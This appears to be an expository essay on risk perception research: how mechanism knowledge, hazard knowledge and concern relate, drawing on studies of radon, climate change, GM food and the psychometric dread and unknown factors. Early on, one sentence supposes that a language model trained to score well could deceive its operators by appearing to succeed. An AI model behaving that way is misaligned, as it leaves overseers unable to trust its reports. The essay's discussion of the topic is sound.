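# Taking a Risk Seriously Without Understanding How It Works: Public Knowledge and Concern About AI

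## What it means to understand a risk and to take it seriously

Risk perception research studies how people judge dangers and respond to them. It took shape in the 1970s, when public opposition to nuclear power and chemical waste puzzled many of the engineers and officials in charge of them. Psychologists, geographers and sociologists have since extended it to floods, earthquakes, medicines, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), a broad term for computer systems that do things that normally require human intelligence. The AI systems now in wide use learn from very large amounts of data to write text, make images and carry out tasks on a computer. Researchers across the field ask how much people need to know about a danger before they take it seriously.

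Some researchers and company heads warn that future AI systems could do grave harm, including through *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct them. The explanation of how present software could lead to that outcome is technical, and most people could not reproduce it. Whether this affects what the public will think and do depends partly on what we mean by "understand" and "take seriously", which can each mean several things.

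### Kinds of knowledge

Carbon monoxide forms when fuel burns with too little air, as it can in a faulty boiler. When someone breathes it in, it binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, over two hundred times as tightly as oxygen does, so too little oxygen reaches the heart and brain. Someone who can explain this has *mechanism knowledge*, which means knowing step by step how a thing works or how it could cause harm. Someone who knows only that boilers can give off a gas that kills people in their sleep has *hazard knowledge*. They know that something is dangerous, and to whom, but not how. From here on, "understanding" on its own means mechanism knowledge.

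Knowing how AI works is different from knowing how it could do harm. Developers build a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well, then training it further to favour the answers that score highest on some measure of quality. This training could lead to harm if a system that scores well by appearing to succeed ends up deceiving its operators. An engineer can know the training in detail without ever having thought about this risk, and someone who has read about the risk in a newspaper can have a rough idea of it while knowing nothing about the training.

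Knowing the remedies for a risk is a separate kind of knowledge. The householder needs to know that alarms exist, where to put one, and to get everybody outside when it sounds. *Efficacy* is the belief that a protective action works and that one can carry it out. Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock (2008), in *The Precaution Adoption Process Model*, argue that detailed instructions are often essential for people who have already decided to protect themselves and uninteresting to people who have not. *Experimental evidence for stages of health behavior change* (1998) reports an experiment on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. The researchers wrote one message about the high risk of radon problems in local homes, for homeowners who had not made up their minds about testing, and another on how to test with little effort, for those who had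 decided to test and needed to order a kit. Homeowners could use either message without knowing how radon harms the lungs.

Researchers sometimes use general science literacy, meaning a grasp of things like atoms, experiments and probability, as a stand-in for knowledge of a specific hazard, though it has no particular connection with boilers or radon. Johnson (1993), in *Advancing Understanding of Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception*, complained that the field treated knowledge as a single quantity that people have more or less of. Many of the studies he reviewed asked for isolated facts, such as the name of the process that generates energy in a nuclear power station. He doubted that anyone needs such facts to think about nuclear power, and he wanted researchers to distinguish between isolated facts, the conceptual structure that connects facts, and personal experience of a hazard.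 Psychologists call a person's own picture of how something works, right or wrong, a *mental model*. Testing a mental model against an expert's picture can mislead, because the expert's picture may be incomplete. Johnson mentions a study of floods whose expert diagram left out the effect of urban building on how much water runs off the land, so the study could not test whether city residents knew about it.

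In one city with widespread chromium waste, some experts worried about a rumour that residents thought chromium was the name of a disease. Johnson thought this mistake was insignificant unless it stopped people from protecting themselves or fully weighing their own risk.

The last concept is *self-rated knowledge*, which is how much people say they know, as opposed to what a test shows. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a well-known method that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil devised to expose the gap. Participants learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a seven-point scale, then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings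 fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. According to Keil's *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), people may come up with only one or two correct components of a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle.

People seem to overestimate their understanding partly because they hear "how does it work?" as "how do I use it?". Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, from staplers to cars. Half the students saw a picture of each device whole, and their ratings averaged 5.37 out of 7. The others saw each device with its parts exposed, and their ratings averaged 4.22. Students were assigned to the groups at random, so the pictures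 of exposed parts probably lowered the ratings by bringing the mechanism to mind. People who use a chatbot daily could easily make the same mistake and report that they understand AI well when they mainly know how to use it.

### Degrees of seriousness

Taking a risk seriously means, at a minimum, believing that it is real. A person may also judge how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and this judgement is called *perceived risk*. *Worry* is the feeling that goes with it, which can be weak even when the judgement is grave. *Concern* means perceived risk and worry together, though many studies measure only one, and researchers sometimes use the three terms interchangeably.

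How likely people think a risk is and how much they fear it are only partly related. Ferrer, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?*, give the example of a brain tumour. Most people would rate their own chance of getting one as very low, but some of them fear it anyway. Some also have a gut sense that they are vulnerable, whatever their estimate or fear, because they can easily picture the diagnosis. In a pilot study of 116 people, the correlation between judged likelihood and fear ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the illness and the occasion, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

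So it matters which of these a researcher asks about. Van der Linden (2017), in *Determinants and Measurement of Climate Change Risk Perception, Worry, and Concern*, asks how far the result depends on the choice of measure. His "hierarchy of concern" has four components: likelihood, severity, general concern and personal worry. According to Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2020), in *Political Orientation Moderates the Relationship Between Climate Change Beliefs and Worry*, he prefers personal worry for explaining behaviour or support for policy.

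Ranking risks requires more than worrying about each one. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind and how highly people rank it against other issues, for instance when they decide how to vote. Ferrer and colleagues built a ranking into their main measure. They asked participants to imagine that they could prevent some conditions from ever happening to them, but not all. Participants then assigned priorities to 32 conditions, ranging from static shocks to a serious heart attack, with at most four at each priority level. In a small check with 40 other people, the priority they gave a condition correlated more strongly with their intention to protect themselves from it (0.74) than with how often they said they did so (0.47).

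Supporting a policy and making a sacrifice are both stronger signs of taking a risk seriously than ranking it among other risks. People can tell an interviewer that the government should regulate something without giving anything up, but paying higher prices for it, losing a convenience or changing their vote requires a sacrifice. Johnson points out that the burden of acting may stop people. Repairs to keep radon out can be too expensive, and an interested parent may miss a public briefing for lack of child care. He thinks apathy is a reasonable response in people who lack resources or any sense of control. This matters for AI because householders can't buy a device that protects them against loss of control of AI. The available remedies are mostly laws, standards and agreements between states, so most people would have to act on the risk through politics.

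These degrees do not follow a strict order, since somebody can support a safety law without feeling any worry. Weinstein and colleagues describe a more orderly sequence for precautions that an individual can take. A person is first unaware of the hazard, then aware of it but not engaged by it, then undecided about what to do. The person then decides whether to act, and those who decide to act may begin the precaution and, where it needs repeating, keep it up. The scheme is useful because it distinguishes between people who all take no precaution but for different reasons. People who have never heard of a hazard lack basic information, while those who have considered the precaution and decided against it can be quite well informed and are harder to persuade.

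Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that what someone thinks about a thing differs from how they feel about it and does not translate directly into what they do. The vast majority of questions in their database of AI opinion surveys are about what people think, so there is less evidence on how people feel about AI or what they do about it.

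### Where knowledge and seriousness come apart

A householder might buy a carbon monoxide alarm, fix it near the boiler and test it every month, yet say only that the gas is poisonous if a child asked how it kills. This person believes the risk is real, has spent money on a precaution and has kept it up, with almost no mechanism knowledge. The householder does have hazard knowledge and knowledge of remedies, which seem to account for both the belief and the precaution.

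Doctors who smoke are the opposite case. A doctor can describe how tobacco smoke damages the lining of the lungs and the walls of the arteries better than almost any patient can. Yet *Smoking Prevalence among Physicians*, a meta-analysis that pooled 246 studies covering 497,081 physicians, put the share who smoked at 21%, though it has fallen over time. Nicotine is addictive, and many of these doctors may worry a lot and wish they could stop. Their smoking shows that people can understand a risk without acting on it, but it is little evidence about whether people can understand a risk without worrying about it.

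Radon is a clearer example, because addiction can't explain why people leave their homes untested. Weinstein and colleagues report that in a high-risk region in 1986, half the people interviewed had never thought about testing their homes. All of them had said they knew what radon was, and most had answered more than half the questions on a knowledge test correctly.

It is not obvious how far this applies to AI. Carbon monoxide is about as easy a case as one could choose, because it kills people every year, no expert disputes the danger, and an alarm is cheap. AI catastrophe has no such record of deaths, experts disagree about how likely it is, and people cannot buy a simple device that warns them of it.

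### The argument that understanding must come first

People who want the public to take AI risk seriously often assume that the public must first learn how the danger arises. Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People act on a risk only if they believe it is real.
2. They believe it is real only if they see how the harm could come about.
3. The public does not see how AI could cause grave harm.
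4. So the public will not act on the risk until somebody teaches it.

This is related to the deficit model, the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks knowledge and that teaching people will resolve the disagreement.

The link between action and belief is weaker than it first appears. Tenants live with alarms because the law makes landlords fit them, and people insure their houses against fires they do not expect. Still, people seem rarely to take trouble voluntarily over something they regard as impossible. To test this, a researcher would need to look for people who take a precaution while denying the danger, and find out whether habit, law or their neighbours' example explains it.

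Most of the dispute is about whether people have to see how a harm could happen before they believe in it. The householder with the alarm believes in a danger they cannot explain, so this is not true of everyone. It could still be true that people believe more readily, or more firmly, when they can follow the steps. Testing this would require comparing the beliefs of people who score differently on tests of how the harm happens or, better still, explaining it to some people and not to others.

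Self-ratings cannot establish whether the public understands how AI could cause grave harm, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants illustrate. Finding out requires test questions, or open questions that ask people to describe in their own words how AI could lead to disaster. The test questions would have to cover the ways AI could cause harm, since someone can know how a chatbot works without knowing these.

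The phrase "see how" is where I would expect the argument to break, if it breaks.

Understanding how a risk works can mean having some story about how things go wrong, or being able to give a correct account step by step. Anyone who argues that the public does not believe in AI risk because it lacks understanding must use the same meaning throughout. Belief may plausibly require some story, but the public already has one, since films about machines that turn on their makers are older than the computer. The public probably lacks a correct account, but if belief required one, people would have to disbelieve in most of the dangers they know of, given how little they can explain about a lock or a bicycle.

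Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would be weaker than it seems, because the premises make understanding necessary for action but not sufficient. The radon survey gives reason to doubt that understanding is enough. Anyone who proposes spending money on teaching therefore needs evidence that the lessons lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done.

### Four separate questions

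Disputes about public understanding tend to run together four questions that call for different evidence.

People can be concerned about a risk without understanding it. One clear case is enough to show this, and there are many in everyday life, but showing that such concern is possible doesn't establish how common it is.

To find out whether understanding and concern go together across a population, a researcher needs a survey that tests knowledge and measures concern in the same people. A correlation would not show whether one causes the other. Knowledge may cause worry, worry may lead people to read about the risk, or schooling and politics may shape both. Weinstein and colleagues note that people who have thought about taking a precaution are likely to know more about it, which is what one would expect if interest came before knowledge.

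Only an experiment, or something close to one, can show whether teaching people the mechanism changes their concern. Knowledge and concern could be strongly correlated even if teaching has no effect, because the people who know the mechanism may have been worried before they learned it. Teaching could also have an effect where there is no correlation, if hardly anyone in the population has yet had the mechanism explained to them. That effect could be to reduce concern, since a person who learns how something works may find it less alarming.

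Surveys and experiments alone cannot settle whether it is reasonable to be concerned about a danger one does not understand, because that is a question about what people ought to believe. Keil's work does bear on the standard one should set. He observes that most researchers who use brain scanners have a very modest grasp of how the machine's signals become the final results, and that they rely on colleagues who know. If scientists may do this in their own laboratories, it would be odd to call a householder's fear of carbon monoxide unreasonable just because it rests on other people's word. Whether such a fear is reasonable then depends largely on whose word it is. Of two people who worry about AI equally and understand it equally little, one who got the worry from a film has little reason for it compared with one who got it from a source with a good record on such matters.

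## Whether people who know more science see risks as experts do

Surveys can test the deficit model's prediction that people who know more science hold views closer to those of experts. If the prediction is right, people who know more should worry less about eating genetically modified food, which most scientists think is safe, and more about global warming, which climate scientists think is a grave danger.

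### Where the deficit model came from

The best-known official statement of this idea is a 1985 report on the public understanding of science by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Its working group, led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer, urged scientists to treat explaining their work as a duty, and expected people who understood science better to make better decisions. As Allum, Sturgis and colleagues recount in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), scientists and governments in Europe and North America feared that growing public suspicion of science would lead to major cuts in research funding. Surveys in the 1980s then found that most people knew little textbook science. This made it easy to conclude that ignorance explained the suspicion, and that people would object less to nuclear power or genetic engineering if they understood the science.

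Critics gave the "deficit model" its name. Some thought that trust in scientists, regulators and industry mattered more than knowledge. Johnson objected to the assumption that experts know everything important about a hazard. Officials who assume this can ignore what citizens think about policy, on the grounds that citizens either don't know what they are talking about or will agree with the experts once they are taught. He also pointed out that experts are often least certain about the hazards on which public ignorance upsets them most, such as nuclear power and chemical waste. When experts disagree, as they do about AI catastrophe, the public has no single expert view to move towards.

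### Science quizzes in forty countries

Allum and colleagues tested the basic prediction on 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries, dating from 1989 to 2004. They analyzed the raw answers rather than pooling published results, which is the usual method in reviews of this kind. This let them treat every survey alike and include surveys that nobody had written up. Some surveys contained a short quiz on textbook science, with true-or-false items such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves. Others had a quiz on biology and genetics. The surveys also asked about attitudes to science in general or to particular fields, including nuclear power and genetically modified food. For each pairing of a quiz with a set of attitudes, the researchers estimated how strongly the two were related after adjusting for age, sex and education, which produced 499 estimates.

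People who scored one standard deviation above the mean on the quiz, better than about five people in six, were on average 0.08 standard deviations more favourable to science or technology. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and 53rd percentiles. The relationship is tiny but robust. When the researchers added 200 imaginary results of zero, to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average fell only to 0.05. The relationship also varied little between countries. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later used a 2018 survey of 144 countries and found a positive relationship in all but one.

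The relationship varied by topic. The figure for textbook knowledge and approval was 0.14 for science in general, not reliably different for nuclear power, and close to zero for genetically modified food. Approval of genetically modified food was somewhat more closely related to knowledge of biology and genetics. Adding up the estimates in the researchers' model gives about 0.07 for that knowledge, against 0.03 for textbook knowledge. Knowledge relevant to the technology seems to matter more than general textbook knowledge, though even its relationship with approval is weak.

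Most of these figures are only indirect evidence about risk, because approving of science is different from judging a hazard. The questions on nuclear power are the most relevant, since one asked how dangerous nuclear power stations are. People who knew more textbook science were very slightly more likely to view nuclear power favourably, as the deficit model predicts. They were also slightly less likely to view environmental science favourably, though this link was even weaker. But one of the environmental questions asked whether modern science will solve our environmental problems with little change to our way of life, and a well-informed person might disagree because they take those problems seriously.

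### Climate change and group loyalties

The deficit model also holds that many people worry less about climate change than scientists do because they know less science. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), using a nationally representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk that climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity from 0 to 10. They also took a standard quiz on physics and biology, which asks, for instance, whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria.

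They also answered fourteen mathematical word problems. In one, they had to work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is ten cents, but the right answer is five, so the problem partly tests whether people check their first thought. The researchers cared about this because, in one version of the deficit model, the public misjudges risks through poor reasoning as well as a lack of facts. Climate change is remote and abstract, so people who go by gut feeling might underrate its risks.

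People who did better on the quiz or the word problems were, on average, slightly less concerned. The correlation with perceived risk was −0.05 for quiz scores and −0.09 for the word problems. Both are very small, but the deficit model predicts positive correlations.

The participants' values made far more difference. The researchers asked how people felt about social ranks and about society interfering with individual choices. Those who favoured ranks and disliked interference, whom the researchers call hierarchical individualists, rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average. Egalitarian communitarians, who leaned the other way on both, rated it at 7.4. This gap was wider among people who scored higher on the two tests combined, though it should have been narrower if it came from ignorance or sloppy thinking. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians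 (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The two groups also disagreed about nuclear power, and that gap was also wider among people with higher scores.

Kahan and colleagues explain this by what people risk when they disagree with their group. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but it can lose them their friends. A worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who shows anxiety about climate change may find that his colleagues avoid him, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. People therefore have a reason to believe what their group believes, and those who are good with evidence are better at finding support for those beliefs and explaining away evidence against them. The researchers call this their best provisional interpretation and want experiments to test it. A simpler possible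 explanation is that people who do well on science quizzes follow politics more closely and so know better which opinion goes with their side.

Johnson's review includes an older finding that suggests something similar. In a California referendum on nuclear power, well-informed voters voted according to their ideology, while less informed voters took the position of the group that mattered most to them.

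The gap widens only slightly as scores rise. Correlations of 0.08 and −0.12 are about as weak as the relationships that Allum and colleagues found, so most of the four-point gap must also exist among people with low scores. More of the usual science education would probably neither close the gap nor widen it by much. The results are strong evidence against the idea that Americans dismiss climate change because they know too little science in general. They don't show what people who know a lot about climate change in particular would think, because the quiz covered physics and biology but not the climate.

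### Which knowledge the test measures

Studies of other hazards had already given conflicting answers. About half of the nuclear studies that Johnson reviewed found that people who knew more technical facts supported nuclear power. The rest found no difference, or found that opponents knew more. People who knew more facts were less concerned about hazardous waste cleanup but more concerned about earthquakes, car crashes and radon.

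These results look less contradictory if we consider whether the facts people know help them judge the risk. Knowing that uranium fuels a reactor doesn't help someone judge whether the reactor is safe, but knowing what has leaked into the local groundwater may give them a reason to want protection from it. In one of the studies, people who knew more about groundwater pollution were more likely to demand protection. Johnson also mentions poor and working-class people who became environmental activists. As they learned more, they became more afraid, and angry at what they saw as the government's betrayal. Presumably much of what they had learned was about how officials behaved, which a test of chemistry knowledge would not measure.

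Research on climate change had the same measurement problem. In *Consumers' knowledge about climate change*, Tobler, Visschers and Siegrist (2012) complained that researchers had no standard way to measure what people know about the subject, and they developed a longer test in a survey of the Swiss public. Two of them then joined a larger project. In *Knowledge as a driver of public perceptions about climate change reassessed*, Shi, Visschers and colleagues (2016) argued that knowledge had seemed unimportant in earlier research because researchers had measured it badly.

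Physics Today's *Different kinds of knowledge tied to concern about climate change* (2016) summarises a survey of 2,495 people in the United States, Canada, China, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The survey tested three kinds of knowledge. Physical knowledge covers facts such as how carbon dioxide is produced. Knowledge of causes covers the human role in climate change, and knowledge of consequences covers the global and local effects that scientists predict.

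People who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, even after the researchers allowed for their values. People who knew more about the physics were either less concerned or no different. *What makes us care about climate change?* (2016), a press release from the University of Michigan, reports that knowledge of the consequences was also strongly linked to greater concern. Joseph Arvai, one of the researchers, suggests in the release that technical detail draws attention away from the people and communities at gravest risk, but the survey did not test this.

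Physical knowledge, the most technical of the three kinds, was the only one not associated with concern. Knowledge of consequences is mostly hazard knowledge, and knowledge of causes falls between hazard knowledge and technical knowledge. A person can know that burning coal and oil warms the planet without knowing how carbon dioxide traps heat. So even the survey with the strongest evidence linking knowledge to concern gives little support to the idea that people need to understand a mechanism step by step to take a risk seriously.

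Another problem is that the questions about causes partly measure belief. Someone who knows what climate scientists claim but thinks they are wrong would presumably give the "wrong" answer when asked whether humans are responsible. People who believe that humans are heating the planet can also be expected to worry about it more. *Belief-neutral Versus Belief-linked Knowledge as Predictors of Climate-change Opinions*, which uses American survey data from 2016 and 2021, separates facts tied to a position on climate change from neutral ones. Knowing the neutral facts was less necessary for believing in climate change than knowing the others, and trust in science mattered more than either kind of knowledge.

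The same doubt applies to Open Society Foundations' *From climate change awareness to climate crisis action* (2020), which reports a survey in nine countries. People who were aware that humans cause climate change felt much more urgency and concern about it. The report concludes that teaching people more would probably increase their sense of urgency, but people tend to adopt these two beliefs together, so the correlation is weak evidence for that.

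Arvai drew a broader conclusion from the six-country survey. In *Climate change*, an account of the research on the University of Michigan's site, he argues that culture plays a relatively small role and knowledge a larger one, and that earlier researchers had used American political ideologies as a stand-in for culture. He and Kahan may both be right about the places they studied. Group loyalty can outweigh knowledge in a country where opinions on climate change have become part of political identity, and matter much less elsewhere. *Global Public Concerns about Climate Change*, an analysis of a 2021 poll in 121 countries, fits this reading because it found that education predicted concern. Being harmed by severe weather also predicted concern, and that experience can worry someone who has never learned any climate science.

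### People who think they know

Self-rated and tested knowledge can relate very differently to people's views of a risk, as they do for genetically modified food. In a Pew Research Center poll of Americans, 88% of scientists but only 37% of other adults thought such food was safe to eat. In December 2017, researchers asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how much it concerned them. Participants then rated their own understanding of it, on a scale adapted from one Rozenblit and Keil had used for zips and can openers. Finally, they took a 15-item science quiz that included five items on genetics.

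People who opposed genetically modified food more strongly scored lower on the knowledge quiz but rated their own understanding higher. Each step up the seven-point scale of opposition went with a drop of about 1.35 points on the quiz (scored from −45 to 45) and a rise of about 0.26 points in self-rated understanding (out of 7). Self-rated understanding rose with quiz scores among people with mild objections, but fell as scores rose among the most extreme opponents.

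To check whether opponents were claiming knowledge to justify the strong opinion they had just given, the researchers asked 537 other people to rate their understanding first. The results hardly changed. They found the same pattern for gene therapy, in which doctors alter a patient's genes to treat disease. In France and Germany, stronger opponents also rated their understanding higher, but their quiz scores were only slightly lower, a difference that could be due to chance. In a 2005 European survey, stronger opponents scored reliably lower in 20 of 25 countries.

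One weakness is that the quiz and the self-rating covered different subjects. An opponent who has read a lot about seed patents and weedkillers may know a good deal about genetically modified crops but very little about electrons. This can't be the whole explanation, because the genetics items alone gave the same result, and 73% of respondents in the follow-up gave food safety or health as their main objection, to which basic genetics is relevant. Someone who thinks ordinary tomatoes contain no genes, a mistake that Allum and colleagues' surveys tested for, has a poor basis for judging whether a modified tomato is dangerous.

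Sturgis and colleagues found that people who rated their scientific knowledge higher had more favourable attitudes to science in general, as did people who scored higher on tests. The pattern for genetically modified food also did not hold for climate change. The researchers who found that pattern asked another 499 Americans the climate version of their questions, and found no reliable relationship between self-rated or tested knowledge and rejecting the scientific consensus. They attributed this to politics, since Americans divide by party over climate change but hardly at all over genetically modified food.

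### What the sheep farmers knew

All of this research treats the expert view as the standard. The best-known challenge to that is the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. Rain brought radioactive caesium down on the hills, and the government restricted the movement and sale of sheep that had grazed there. Officials at first expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted more than twenty years. The forecast was based on clay soils, which hold on to caesium, but the hills have peaty soil, where the grass kept taking it up.

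The farmers rejected the officials' confidence. According to Johnson, they were used to uncertainty in their own work, and they already doubted what officials had told them about radiation from a nearby nuclear reprocessing plant. They also knew from experience that conditions vary from one piece of land to the next, which made them wary of general statements. Scientific data later supported their caution.

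Officials also misjudged what the farmers wanted to know. They offered to scan the farmers' bodies for radioactivity but refused to analyse their water, and could not understand why this made people angry. The farmers could do nothing with the result of a body scan, but they could have changed their water supply if it had turned out to be contaminated.

The farmers knew their land and the record of the people advising them, and both gave them good reason to distrust a confident forecast. That does not mean they understood radiation better than the scientists did, and they probably could not have explained how caesium gets from soil into grass. Judged by a science quiz, they would simply have been people who knew less and disagreed with the experts.

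Johnson mentions a similar case in the United States, where housewives identified local health effects of a weedkiller. The Environmental Protection Agency resisted for a long time before it severely restricted the product. People retell such cases because the lay people turned out to be right, so the cases can't be used to judge how often local experience misleads. Johnson also warns that lay knowledge is not necessarily better than expert knowledge. But given these cases, we can't safely assume that people are ignorant just because they disagree with experts.

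### What remains of the deficit model

A defender of the deficit model can fairly object that the quizzes are crude, but better quizzes would not turn a correlation of this size into a strong one. Allum and colleagues accept that the standard science quiz has low reliability and too many easy questions. People who guess on a true-or-false item are right half the time, and a few survey questions measure attitudes only roughly. Random errors like these make a correlation look weaker than it is. If both measures were 60% reliable, for example, a true correlation of 0.13 would show up as about 0.08.

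The more promising defence is that the right kind of knowledge matters more than general science literacy. Knowledge of biology predicts attitudes to genetically modified food better than knowledge of textbook science does. In all six countries, people who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, although the relationship was weakest in China. Arvai concludes that educating the public is "not a lost cause". On this view, campaigners should teach people what causes a particular danger and whom it will hurt, rather than try to make everyone scientifically literate.

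This is more plausible than the original deficit model, but it gives up the claim that ignorance of science is the main reason people disagree with experts, and much of what it would teach people is hazard knowledge. Experiments would still have to show that teaching people changes how concerned they are. Allum and colleagues avoid claiming that knowledge causes favourable attitudes, and the climate surveys can't show that it causes concern.

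## When not understanding a danger makes it more frightening

Some writers on risk think people are more afraid of a danger when they don't understand it. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, an article for journalists, lists this as one of several factors that increase fear, and gives nuclear power and industrial chemicals as examples. If this is true, the people who know least about how a technology works could worry about it most, and explaining it might calm them.

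The claim resembles a well-known finding. Starting in the late 1970s, psychologists asked people to rate dozens of hazards and found that the ratings varied along two main dimensions, which they named "dread risk" and "unknown risk". The ratings give little support to the idea that people fear what they do not know, although the name "unknown risk" suggests it.

### From ratings to two factors

The research began as a reply to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who in 1969 tried to estimate how much risk society accepts in return for a benefit, using economic and accident data. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, Starr thought people would accept about a thousand times more risk from a voluntary activity such as skiing than from an involuntary hazard such as food preservatives, if the benefits were equal. He assumed that society had reached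 roughly the right balance by trial and error. The psychologists doubted this and decided to ask people directly.

For *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. Some ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk, then gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then rated all thirty from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics, such as how voluntarily people take on the risk, how soon death follows, and how precisely scientists know the risk. This is the *psychometric method*, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on numerical scales and then look for patterns in the ratings.

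The researchers averaged the ratings across people, which turned some 20,000 answers into a table with thirty rows and nine columns. Many of the columns rise and fall together. Hazards that people take on voluntarily, for example, also tend to be hazards they think they can control. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying scores from which one could rebuild most of such a table. Each hazard gets a score on each factor, and each scale gets a weight for each factor. With two factors, and with everything measured as a distance from the average, a hazard's rating on a scale should come out close to

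(weight on factor 1 × score on factor 1) + (weight on factor 2 × score on factor 2).

Two factors were enough to represent the nine scales. Researchers name each factor by looking at which scales carry the most weight in it, and the exact make-up shifts a little from study to study. In later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), the *dread factor* combined lack of control, catastrophic and fatal consequences, a gut feeling of dread, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The *unknown factor* reflected whether a risk was new, hard to observe, slow to take effect, and unknown both to science and to the people exposed.

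### Nuclear power, X-rays and bicycles

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 American adults recruited in 2013. Participants ranked the thirty risks in nearly the same order as in 1978 (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the same two factors appeared. The average scores for three of the hazards show how the method distinguishes them.

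| Scale, and what a high score means | Nuclear power | X-rays | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary (1–7) | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Delayed (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Unknown to the people exposed (1–7) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Unknown to science (1–7) | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Controllable (1–7) | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Old and familiar (1–7) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Catastrophic (1–7) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
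| Dreaded (1–7) | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Certain to be fatal (1–7) | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Perceived risk (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 20 | 20 |

Bicycles are low on both factors. Riders choose the risk, can see it, and can reduce it by steering carefully. Nuclear power is high on dread, because people think an accident could kill large numbers at once and that skill would not save them. It is also fairly high on the unknown factor. X-rays are about as unknown, since patients can't sense the radiation and any cancer appears long afterwards, but people do not dread them much.

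On its own, nuclear power is a bad example of fear of the unknown, though it is the usual one. *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that lay people rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of all nine scales, so any of the qualities those scales measured could explain their fear.

Comparing X-rays with nuclear power and bicycles helps to separate the explanations. In the 2013 ratings, participants thought that patients knew slightly less about the risks of X-rays than people exposed to nuclear power knew about its risks, yet they judged nuclear power more than three times as risky. They gave X-rays and bicycles the same risk rating, although they thought cyclists knew their risks far better than patients did. In these comparisons, differences in perceived risk did not match differences in how well people were thought to know the risks.

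In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) suggest that people dread reactors because they associate them with nuclear weapons. Opponents of nuclear power who described the accident they had in mind expected it to happen within their lifetime, kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people, and permanently damage a vast area. Their picture of the accident may have been wrong, but it was detailed, so their fear differs from the fear of something people can't picture.

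### What experts counted as risk

The researchers also asked college students, members of a business and professional club, and a group of risk experts to rank the thirty hazards. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the club members ranked it 8th and the experts 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, well above the lay groups, which ranked them between 17th and 24th. The experts also ranked swimming 10th, while the students ranked it last.

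Lack of knowledge could explain these gaps, but the researchers found another possible explanation. For 25 of the hazards, they found technical estimates of annual deaths. The experts' judgements of risk followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat "risk" and "annual deaths" as the same thing, and their judgements were unrelated to any of the nine scales. Lay people's judgements of risk followed the technical estimates only moderately, even though lay people gave somewhat similar estimates when asked about annual deaths. They had other things in mind when judging risk, especially how bad a disaster could be.

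The possible size of a disaster accounted for much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its estimated deaths. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the coming year were disastrous for nuclear power, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any one year. By that standard, lay people were probably far too pessimistic. But a committee that reviewed the study concluded that it had certainly understated its margins of error, so the standard was less reliable than it looked.

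Someone who learned every annual death toll on the list could still rank nuclear power first if they thought a small chance of a vast accident should count for more than a steady number of deaths each year. Teaching could correct a mistaken estimate, but it would not settle how much weight each kind of risk should get.

### How much the unknown factor adds

Across hazards, the dread factor predicts perceived risk much better than the unknown factor. In the mid-1980s, Slovic and colleagues called dread the most important factor. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people judged it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it.

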